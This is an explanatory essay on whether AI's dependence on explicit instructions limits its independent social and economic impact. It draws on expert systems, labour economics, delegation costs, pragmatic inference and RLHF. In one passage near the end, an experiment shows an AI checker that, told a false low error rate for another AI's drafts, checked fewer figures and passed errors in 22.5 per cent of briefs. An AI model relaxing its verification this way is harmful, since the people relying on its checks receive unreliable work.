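# Whether brittleness and the need for detailed instructions limit AI's independent effect on society

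## What does it mean for a machine to do only what it is told?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them, such as diagnosing a disease or translating a letter. Some people have long argued that these machines will have little effect of their own on the economy or politics, because people must tell them everything in detail and they fail as soon as a case departs from those instructions. On this view, a computer is a tool like a lathe, and the people who use it are responsible for any changes in society. Whether this is right depends partly on how current systems behave and partly on what counts as "telling" a machine something, which people were disputing before the electronic computer existed.

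### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer controlled by punched cards, but he never finished building it. In notes on the design published in 1843, Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order ..."

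Lovelace's own worked example shows how much an order could cover. To compute the Bernoulli numbers, she laid out twenty-five cards, each ordering one arithmetical operation. The same cards would work for every later number in the sequence, because the engine could repeat a group of cards, and at one point its next step depended on whether a result was zero. So whoever gave the orders had to know the procedure but did not have to foresee each case. Lovelace also expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because putting formulae into a form it could run would help people understand them in new ways.

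A century later the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, named the remark "Lady Lovelace's Objection". One of his two replies was that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought that people who deny this can happen assume that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines are predictable, but a weaker one to the argument about impact, because a machine can surprise its programmer and still need an instruction for every step.

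Turing's other, deeper reply is about learning. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a human in conversation. He proposed instead to write a much simpler "child" program and educate it with rewards, punishments and orders in some language. (Developers today do something related when they train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.) The teacher of such a machine, Turing wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas an ordinary programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment. The teacher supplies lessons and verdicts, and the machine develops its own procedure by adjusting itself in response. It still does what people told it to do, in a sense, but nobody told it how. Turing accepted that the results of a learnt process are not certain.

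### Why people called early AI programs brittle

Much of the field spent the following decades writing rules. By the early 1980s its best-known products were expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then statements. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) used MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, to show what was lacking.

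MYCIN prompted the doctor for symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched the recorded facts. A chain of these steps led to a recommended course of antibiotics. When used as its designers intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about the same as specialists.

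If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then from diarrhoea, which has to be treated first. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death, so it had no way to detect that the advice was absurd. When given a bacterium identified only after the program was finished, it just printed "unrecognized response".

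McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. The cholera case is the more dangerous of the two failures, since a program that prints "unrecognized response" at least prompts the doctor to look elsewhere. McCarthy judged that MYCIN did reasonably well provided that its user had common sense. A year earlier, in *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he had argued more generally that until programs have common sense, a human has to use theirs to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. Brittleness therefore affects a machine's place in society, because someone has to judge the program's advice before it is applied to a patient.

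Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, a column he wrote at a NASA research centre, argued that designers could not add enough rules to overcome brittleness, because no one can write a rule for something they do not know that they do not know. A diagnostic program written before medicine understood the immune system could not have identified any immune disease, and pooling its rules with those of other programs would not have helped. Rules also describe skilled action from the outside and leave out much of the skill, a problem economists know in one version as Polanyi's paradox. Baseball players asked how they hit a home run are likely to say that the ball was just hanging in the air, which gives an engineer nothing to build from. Denning suggested building a robot that swings at pitches, watches its own results and accumulates experience, a version of Turing's learning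 machine.

### Why no request states all its conditions

Requests made on the spot have a gap similar to the one in rules written in advance. The standard illustration comes from *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks, cannot see any, and asks where it is. The second replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

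If someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, "Yes, in the cells of the eggplant" is true but no use to a thirsty person. Asking for liquid water in a container doesn't solve the problem, because a puddle in the vegetable drawer or the brine around the olives might qualify. Each rewording rules out one unhelpful answer but leaves others open, and the new words need interpreting too. There is also no one correct list of conditions, since a technician who wants to know what is making the air in the refrigerator damp might be glad to hear about the eggplant. On Meaningness, a website about philosophy, the verdict on whether the answer was true is "It depends", because it depends on why the person asked. Winograd and Flores took the same view in a passage reproduced in *Terry Winograd*, an online collection of quotations, where they say that a fitting answer has to be relevant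 to the asker's background and purpose.

People can give incomplete instructions because listeners fill in what is left unsaid. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, a July 2026 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, builds on this point with the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend will pour a cup or buy one, and nobody has to rule out bringing a bag of raw beans or snatching a stranger's drink. A competent listener guesses well or knows when to ask.

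If no request is ever complete, human assistants also work from incomplete instructions, and the useful question is how much a given machine can fill in. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test for a small part of this ability, the Winograd schema challenge. Quanta Magazine (2021) explained it with a sentence about pouring water from a bottle into a cup "until it was full". Here "it" means the cup, but if "full" is replaced with "empty", "it" means the bottle. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know how pouring works. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, now routinely work out what "it" refers to in such sentences without anyone having written rules about cups for them.

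### Two different failures with one name

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly on cases it was not built, trained or told to handle. The word covers two faults with different causes, and people often confuse them when arguing about AI.

A rule-based program fails when it meets a case its written rules don't cover. Developers instead train a neural network by showing it many examples and adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs match the ones they want. The trained network will produce some output for nearly any input, but it fails when an input, or the wording of a request, differs from the examples in the wrong way. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network may have learned to detect either cows or any large animal against a green background. Both fit the examples equally well, so the difference shows only when the network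 is given a photograph of a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach.

MYCIN failed on cholera because its rules did not cover the disease. It had no training data for a case to differ from, since it learned nothing from examples, and odd phrasing was not a problem because doctors typed only single words or standard phrases. A speech recogniser trained on recordings does not depend on rules about accents, but it may make mistakes on an accent that was rare in those recordings. These are separate faults with different remedies. Adding rules helped MYCIN one disease at a time, while more varied recordings can improve the recogniser even on voices that no engineer had thought about. Evidence that expert systems were brittle is therefore weak evidence about language models, and a language model that copes with requests its makers never foresaw may still go wrong when someone rephrases one of them.

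### Specifications, agents and two kinds of impact

A *specification* is everything a person must state about a task (its goal, rules, materials and background) for a system to do it acceptably. Its length depends on who receives it. A neighbour who has fed the cat before needs only the dates, but a stranger needs a page of notes, including how to open the back door. An *underspecified instruction*, such as an order for birthday flowers with no delivery date, omits information that the result depends on. *Literal instruction-following* means acting on the words of a request without supplying what the speaker took for granted, as in the eggplant answer.

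That answer lacked *goal inference*, the skill of working out what someone wants from their words, their situation and general knowledge. The blogger Sebastian Spicker gives the example of someone wondering aloud whether to drive to the car wash. Without being told, the listener should gather that the car needs washing and so has to make the trip, and that cycling there would be pointless.

An *agent* is an AI model set up to take many actions in sequence, with tools, towards a goal. A system that opens an airline's site, picks a flight to Lisbon, pays and enters it in the calendar is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists flights is not. Both may use the same model. Schneier and Raghavan explain that the difference is the harness, ordinary code that controls when the model runs and gives it access to things like a browser or a payment system. They cite the researcher Simon Willison, who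 asked an agent running on Fable, a model from the company Anthropic, to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. He specified the goal and almost none of the steps. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, made a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements, and it found the bug.

Agents make it necessary to distinguish two kinds of effect. *Mediated impact* consists of effects that people bring about by using a system as an instrument, as when a shopkeeper asks a chatbot which umbrellas sell well, considers the answer and orders fifty. *Independent impact* consists of effects that follow from what a system does without a person deciding each step, as when the shop's agent monitors the weather forecast and the till, and orders the fifty umbrellas overnight. In both cases a person wanted the shop stocked, so "independent" does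 not mean that the machine has its own purposes. Nor does it mean that the effects are larger. Lovelace expected the Analytical Engine to affect science through the people who used it, and such mediated effects can be very large. A shopkeeper who approves two hundred orders a day without reading them is a borderline case, because the approval is only a formality.

### Caps and delays

A limit on AI can be a *cap*, which remains however much AI improves, or a *delay*, which improvement eventually removes. For example, a client might ask a decorator for "a nice blue". If the decorator does not yet know which blues suit a north-facing room, the limit is a delay, because the decorator can learn this with experience. But the limit may be a cap if the client has not decided which blue she wants, because even a highly skilled decorator could then only ask her or choose for her.

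The early critics and defenders of AI disagreed about whether the gaps in written rules could be closed. Denning thought such rules would always have blind spots, however much effort went into them, while McCarthy treated the gaps as unfinished work. Replying to Winograd and Flores, McCarthy (1986) admitted that the refrigerator question was a problem for earlier formal methods. He expected to solve it by extending newer ones, in particular non-monotonic reasoning, a kind of logic in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, and perhaps also by describing contexts formally.

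The critics were largely right about hand-written rules. McCarthy was right that machines would get better at common sense, but the improvement came mostly from training on examples, not from the logic he had in mind. A limit can cap one way of building machines but only delay AI as a whole, so anyone who claims a cap has to say what it applies to. A delay can also be long. McCarthy published his first paper on programs with common sense in 1958, and some sixty years passed before a computer could answer a question like the one about the refrigerator with any reliability.

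## How is the need for detailed instructions supposed to limit AI's impact?

The view that AI will have little effect of its own rests on an argument with four steps:

1. An AI system can do a task acceptably only if someone gives it a full specification.
2. Writing a specification takes scarce human effort. Where people's knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but cannot put it into words, nobody can write one at all.
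3. People therefore stay involved in every task the system does.
4. The system's independent impact is therefore small.

Suppose the owner of a small business wants an AI system to chase unpaid invoices. She has to explain when to send a reminder, how firm it should be and when to give up. She also knows that one customer always pays late in August and that another is about to place a large order, and she may not think to mention either. If she has to explain all of this for every invoice, she might as well write the reminders herself.

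Each step can be tested with different evidence. A full specification is unnecessary if agents do well in experiments where researchers remove information from a request. The claim about human effort fails if requests take little time to write, or if machines can learn tacit skills without anyone describing them. Records of agents working for hours without help would count against the claim that people stay involved in every task. Even if people do stay involved, AI's independent impact could be large when each person's part is brief, or when a badly instructed system does a lot of damage before anyone notices.

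The reasoning also has a gap, because a set of instructions can take a long time to write and still serve many tasks. The owner might need a whole afternoon to write down her rules, but the system could then apply them to thousands of invoices while she does something else. The need for detailed instructions keeps people involved in every task only if every task needs new instructions, or if someone has to check each result.

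### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

Economists worked out this argument in the most detail, although they were trying to explain something else: why employers wanted more educated workers as computers spread. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated each job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. The word does not mean dull or easy here. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine, but driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not, because nobody could write down the rules that people use to see. (Machines have since learned to do both.)

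Their first example of a computer was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to specify a single picture, a portrait of Jacquard in black and white silk. The same cards could weave that portrait repeatedly, but a portrait of anyone else would need a new set.

The model that Autor and colleagues built on this idea has one main equation:

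Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Q is output, R is routine work done by people, C is work done by computers, and N is nonroutine work, which only people can do. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much output depends on nonroutine work. Because the equation adds R and C, a computer can fully replace a person at routine work. N multiplies the rest, so without nonroutine work there is no output. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and the pay for routine work falls to match the price of a machine that does the same work. Meanwhile, each hour of nonroutine work becomes more productive. For example, a lawyer can draw on a more complete search of past cases. If β is one half, quadrupling the routine work doubles what the same nonroutine staff produce.

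In this model, the need for explicit instructions protects some workers from competition but doesn't set a fixed limit on output. To test the model, the three economists combined official descriptions of each occupation with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onwards, routine work declined and nonroutine analysis and communication grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same shifts were small and statistically insignificant, which makes it less likely that an older trend was responsible. The model could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

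A programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing instructions for it, but people do many things without knowing the steps. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) names this obstacle after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. Autor's example is recognising a chair, which a schoolchild can do almost every time without being able to explain how. An engineer might define a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back, but many chairs lack one of these, and if the engineer relaxes the definition, tables start to qualify.

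Autor still expected computers to affect jobs and wages. He argued that when a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks usually become more valuable. A construction worker with an excavator can move far more earth than one with a shovel, but the site still produces nothing without workers to guide the machines. A worker who can use only a shovel, however, is likely to see his wages fall.

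### What the theory explained about jobs

In the late twentieth century, routine tasks were most common in middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping, clerical work and factory production. Nonroutine tasks were concentrated at the top of the pay scale, where managers and professionals solved problems and persuaded people, and at the bottom, where cleaners, cooks and care workers adapted to different settings and people. If computers take over only the work that people can describe in explicit instructions, middle-paid jobs should shrink as a share of employment while jobs at both ends grow, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

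The pattern did appear in the United States between 1980 and 2005. A chart reproduced in *Automation and the middle class* (Siu and Jaimovich, 2019) shows that the share of employment grew in the very lowest-paid occupations and in those from about the 60th percentile of pay upwards, but not in those in between. By Autor's count, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60 per cent of American employment in 1979, 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of employment in middle-wage occupations also fell in all 16 European Union countries he examined, by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points.

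The theory fit the evidence less well after 2000. Growth in highly skilled jobs slowed sharply, and pay in low-wage jobs stopped keeping pace with employment in them. In a commentary published with Autor's paper, Lynch found the account of jobs compelling but was less sure how polarisation would affect wages. Autor doubted that computers had caused the weak job market of the 2000s, because investment in computers and software fell by more than a fifth as a share of the economy between 2000 and 2002. He suspected the bursting of the dot-com bubble, the later financial crisis and competition from Chinese imports.

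*Beyond Job Displacement*, a later study by Autor and Thompson, helps explain why wages can rise in one job and fall in another when both lose the same kind of rule-bound work. It tracked 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and compared two that had looked equally exposed to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent. Software had taken over the accounting clerks' simpler work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations to skilled clerks. For inventory clerks, it took over the harder work of tracking and pricing and left counting and shelving, which many more people could do.

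This history supports only part of the argument about instructions. As the argument assumes, conventional software needed a complete set of rules and failed outside them. This limit determined which jobs computers changed, but the change was still large, even allowing for other causes. Once programmers had written the rules for a task, they did not have to stay involved each time a computer did it. A payroll program, for example, runs every month without anyone deciding each calculation, so it has an independent impact.

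### How machines got around the paradox

In 2014 Autor described two ways to automate work whose rules nobody can state. One is to simplify the surroundings until the rules are easy to write, which he called environmental control. In warehouses that used the Kiva system, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots only carried shelves across a level floor. People stood in one place and did the lifting and packing, which required the eyesight and dexterity to handle thousands of different objects. The same principle explains why robots fitted windscreens in car factories but not in repair shops, where every broken windscreen was different.

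Engineers can also train a machine on examples to infer rules that nobody has written. Autor found the results inconsistent at the time. IBM's Watson computer beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. Some researchers expected more data and computing power to solve such problems, while others suspected that machine learning would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

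Autor has since revised his position. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture he gave at MIT in March 2026, he treated tacit knowledge as the difference between AI and traditional computing. Autor and Thompson write that the need for explicit instruction "was a binding constraint", and that modern AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". They compare two medical programs. An older one might learn to weigh ten variables its designers had chosen, but it would never discover that an eleventh mattered. A modern system can find the eleventh in the data. But it usually cannot explain what it has learned, which Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge". A doctor who cannot inspect the system's reasons has to check its conclusions another way, so part of the human effort may move from writing instructions to checking results.

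People still make the older version of the argument. In August 2026, MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* highlighted a Forbes article that used Polanyi's paradox to explain why AI cannot match an executive's intuition. Autor still thinks high-level judgement and leadership will remain essential, according to *The AI Expertise Paradox* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the paradox alone no longer supports the Forbes claim. It explains why nobody could program such intuition by hand, and a system that learns from examples does not need to be programmed that way.

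Even a system with a great deal of tacit skill can lack ordinary facts. Autor's lecture cites a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some with access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 17 minutes on average instead of 27, and independent graders gave their work higher marks. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT in their real jobs said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work, such as details of their customers or their company's products. A salesperson could state these details if asked, so they are not tacit in Polanyi's sense, but they were not in the training data. Learning from examples therefore removes much of the need for instructions that were once impossible to write, but someone or something still has to supply the local facts.

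Piore raised a deeper objection in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*. He had expected new factory machines to arrive with blueprints that explained how to run them. Instead, engineers, vendors, maintenance workers and operators improvised together to get the machines running. The operators came to understand the work differently from the engineers, struggled to put that understanding into words, and often altered the machines. Piore concluded that tacit knowledge is social and grows out of a particular workplace, so dividing a job into separate tasks can leave out the knowledge that connects those tasks. He read Autor as saying that machines would never fully replace such knowledge, a stronger claim than Autor made in 2014.

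If Piore is right, training on old records would not be enough for some jobs, because nobody recorded the relevant knowledge and it keeps changing. But his examples do not establish a limit on AI's impact. New workers pick up this knowledge by taking part, and a machine that could watch, try things and receive corrections might do so too. For such jobs, written instructions given once would then be less useful than on-the-job training, which also takes up other people's time.

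Talamàs, an economist who works on AI and organisations, says that knowledge nobody can write down is a major economic bottleneck, and that AI is the first technology to automate cognitive work that depends on it. In the model he built with Enrique Ide, which Autor covered in the lecture, computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. Total output is higher when AI agents can work on their own than when they can only advise people, because an agent that only advises cannot do production work. Autor called the model elegant but "profoundly reductive" and said its relevance was unclear. Still, its premise that human time is scarce leads to a practical calculation of how much of that time a job needs after someone has handed it to a machine.

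### When handing over a job pays

Handing a job to an AI agent saves money when specifying the job, checking the result, running the agent and fixing occasional failures cost less in total than doing the job without it. In an invented example, a consultant who earns $50 an hour needs eight hours to write a market report, which costs $400. If she gives the job to an agent, she spends three hours explaining what she wants and an hour and a half checking the result, which costs $225. The agent costs $20 to run, and a 20 per cent chance of a failure that costs $300 to fix adds $60 on average. Using the agent therefore costs $305 on average, $95 less than writing the report herself.

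| | One report | Specifying takes half as long | One specification for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | $150 | $75 | $1.50 |
| Checking | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Running the agent | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Expected cost of failure | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Total per report | $305 | $230 | $156.50 |

She saves $95 on a single report. If the agent infers her meaning better, so that she can explain the job in half the time, the cost falls to $230. If one specification covers a hundred similar reports, each costs about $157. The reports do not have to be identical. Even if ten of them each needed an extra hour of explanation, the average cost would rise by only $5.

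With the other costs unchanged, however, the consultant would lose money by delegating a single report if specifying it took more than 4.9 hours, or if a failure cost more than $775. With this much overhead, a job she could do herself in under 6.1 hours would not be worth delegating. This is why the argument about instructions sounds convincing to anyone who has tried to delegate a small, fiddly job to a machine or a new colleague.

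One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by a business school professor, does a similar calculation with measured figures. It uses *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI evaluation that compared AI models with industry experts on realistic work tasks. The experts took about seven hours to do each task and an hour to check the AI's output, and the model GPT-5.2 matched or beat them 72 per cent of the time. Someone who tried the AI first on every task, checked the result and redid the failures would save three hours per task on average. Checking and redoing take about three of the seven hours, so a saving of three hours leaves roughly one for writing the request.

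People need to write longer requests when they are more particular about the result. The same professor got a complete 1980s-style adventure game, including art, from a prompt of a few sentences, because almost any good game would have satisfied him. For work that needs a specific outcome, he recommends the documents that professions already use to brief people, such as a film director's shot list or the US Marines' five-paragraph order. He concludes that "knowing what to ask for" is the scarce part. A reader replied that an AI can help with this too, by interviewing the user and drafting the brief from the answers. Another pointed out that explaining a plan often leads people to change it. If so, the consultant spent some of her three hours deciding what she wanted, which she would have had to do anyway.

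Some evidence also suggests that, on some problems, people can benefit from AI without being good at writing instructions. In an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, which Autor describes in the lecture, Cruces and colleagues (2026) set a business problem and gave some participants an AI assistant. The more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. The more educated participants wrote more specific instructions, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

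### How much more one person can produce

Even if the agent worked instantly and for free, the consultant would still spend four and a half hours on each report, three specifying the task and one and a half checking the result. In the eight hours that one report used to take, she could finish at most about 1.8 reports (8 ÷ 4.5). Halving the specifying time would cut her time per report to three hours and raise the limit to about 2.7.

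Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the general rule that the speedup can be no greater than the time the job takes by hand divided by the time the worker spends specifying, waiting and checking. Lijo notes that this is a form of Amdahl's law, a 1967 principle of computer design that the part of a job a new tool cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole. The waiting time does not count if the worker can do something else in the meantime.

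Failures keep the real gain below this limit. If the $300 cost of a failure in the consultant's case is six hours of her own time, she spends 5.7 hours per report on average and the gain falls to 1.4 times. Measured gains can fall just as far below the limit. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in *GDPval* roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the machine's time. By Lijo's calculation, an expert who reviews every output from GPT-5, a 2025 model, could work at most 3.6 times faster. When experts also redo the failed work, *GDPval*'s own estimate of the gain is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A more accurate model moves the actual gain closer to 3.6 times, but the gain cannot exceed that limit unless reviewing also gets quicker.

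Repetition and better inference both reduce the time spent on instructions. If one specification covers a hundred reports, the consultant spends about two minutes per report on instructions and an hour and a half on checking, so the limit rises to 5.2 times. An agent that needed no instructions would raise it only to 5.3 times, because checking already takes up almost all of the consultant's remaining time.

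A person can also decide to stop checking. Lijo works out when this makes sense from the average time needed to find an error, the time needed to repair it and the time lost later if nobody catches it. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and loses ten hours if it is missed, checking saves time overall only when more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 per cent confident that a system is below that rate, someone would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding an error. That could be reasonable for a report that a firm produces every day, but it is impossible for a one-off report, which somebody still has to check.

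Stopping too early looks like a productivity gain. In Lijo's example, an analyst takes 90 minutes to write a one-page brief by hand. With AI, she takes 34 minutes if she checks the draft and fixes two wrong figures, and six if she just reads it and is satisfied. Without the checking, her output per hour appears to rise fifteenfold, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures. Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI system checked nine figures in another's briefs. When he told the checker that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when he gave it the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5 per cent of briefs rather than none. The experiment did not involve human checkers, so it only suggests how people would behave.

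These limits apply to each person's output. Economists use similar logic in models of the whole economy, where the work that still needs people limits total growth. Reaching a limit of 1.8 on a single kind of report would still be a large change for the people who write it. If every consultant in a firm reached it, the firm could produce the same number of reports with just over half the staff time, with a person still specifying and checking every one.

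## How can a machine work out what was meant but not said?

An agent that can infer more of what its user means needs a shorter specification, which makes more jobs worth handing over. Suppose a manager called Maya tells an agent, "Send the report to the team." She works with three teams (design, finance and sales), so her instruction is underspecified. The agent has two kinds of evidence about which team she means: where her earlier reports went, and how she usually refers to each team. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two:

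P(goal | words, situation) ∝ P(words | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The probability of a goal, given the words and the situation, is proportional to how likely the goal was beforehand times how likely a person with that goal would be to say those words. In an invented example, half of Maya's reports go to design and a quarter to each of two other teams. She nearly always calls design "the team" and usually calls the others by name.

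| Team | How likely beforehand | How likely she is to call it "the team" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 50% | 85% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Finance | 25% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Sales | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 50 per cent, makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The probability of design would be 50 per cent based on her past reports alone and 74 per cent based on her way of speaking alone.

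An agent rarely has statistics on how someone talks. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this by having an artificial learner use itself as a model of the speaker. The learner works out which instructions it would give for each possible goal and assumes that the speaker chooses words in the same way.

### Why the speaker chose those words

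People usually choose words to help their listener, so a listener can also learn from what they left out. Rational speech act models put this idea into equations. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates them with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. The speaker has one face in mind and can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". If she says "my friend has glasses", which fits two faces, people tend to pick the one with only glasses, because she would probably have mentioned a hat if her friend had one.

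The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only which faces each sentence is true of. This listener is certain after hearing "hat" and torn equally between two faces after hearing "glasses". The speaker prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to the right face, and the real listener reasons backwards from her choice:

Speaker(words | meaning) ∝ Literal listener(meaning | words)ᵅ

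Listener(meaning | words) ∝ Speaker(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the more informative sentence. If α is 1, a speaker whose friend has both a hat and glasses says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third of the time. A speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses", so a listener who hears "glasses" is 75 per cent confident that the friend has no hat. If α is 2, the listener is 83 per cent confident.

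In one experiment that Goodman and Frank review, participants divided $100 in bets among the possible answers, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with their average bets. But such games allow only a few sentences and objects. Participants also tended to do no better than chance when a puzzle needed more rounds of reasoning about the other player. The person who found water in the eggplant behaved like the literal listener, without considering that someone curious about the moisture in vegetables would have asked a different question.

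### What people's actions reveal

People's behaviour is also evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's behaviour to infer a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person values them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified a basic difficulty: many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A man who makes coffee at ten every morning may want the caffeine or just a break from his desk.

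Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two further problems. A robot that adopted the man's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that he works as efficiently as possible, but he would teach the robot better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare beans are. They therefore proposed a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn and ask questions.

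In their example, a person makes two items of office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own work, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but a robot that expects her to teach it can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

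*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers what a person wants from both their words and their actions. It lists the goals the person might have and works out a joint plan for each. A language model then scores how likely someone with each plan would be to say what the person said, and the assistant takes the action with the best expected outcome across all the goals. For example, if someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant should bring three of each. The designers also had to stop the assistant from treating its own behaviour as evidence. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it might infer that the person's goal needed no help.

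An earlier study with a similar model, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), found that people's guesses about a goal closely matched the model's. Instructions made the guesses settle on the true goal much faster, and actions cleared up the remaining ambiguity. But experiments like these use small worlds, such as a puzzle with four coloured gems, where a program can list every possible goal. Nobody could list everything a manager might ask of an agent. The equations define good inference but don't show how a machine could do it for ordinary requests.

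### How language models learn to infer intent

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, rather than programming these equations into it. People's replies depend on what they think the other person meant, so a model that captures some of this predicts the replies better. But prediction alone does not make a model a helpful assistant. Many web pages contain lists of questions, so a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions.

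OpenAI's InstructGPT became the standard example of the next stage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer it.
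3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores.

Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to try to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Training on these ratings therefore rewarded answers that fitted the writer's likely intent. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But they had not written most of the prompts, and they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A model trained this way learns what a typical reader would take a request to mean, which can differ from what the writer meant.

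Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested 22 models at different points in their training to measure what each stage contributes. In one dialogue, someone asks a colleague on a Friday whether he is going to the gym, and he replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what he meant and why he might have preferred this to a plain yes. Another AI model graded the explanations out of ten against reference answers that human annotators had approved. Medium-sized models scored around 6 after pretraining alone, and models also trained on preferences generally scored 8 or more. Much of the ability therefore came from pretraining on human text, before anyone had rated an answer. However, the test provided all the relevant context, which an agent often has to look for.

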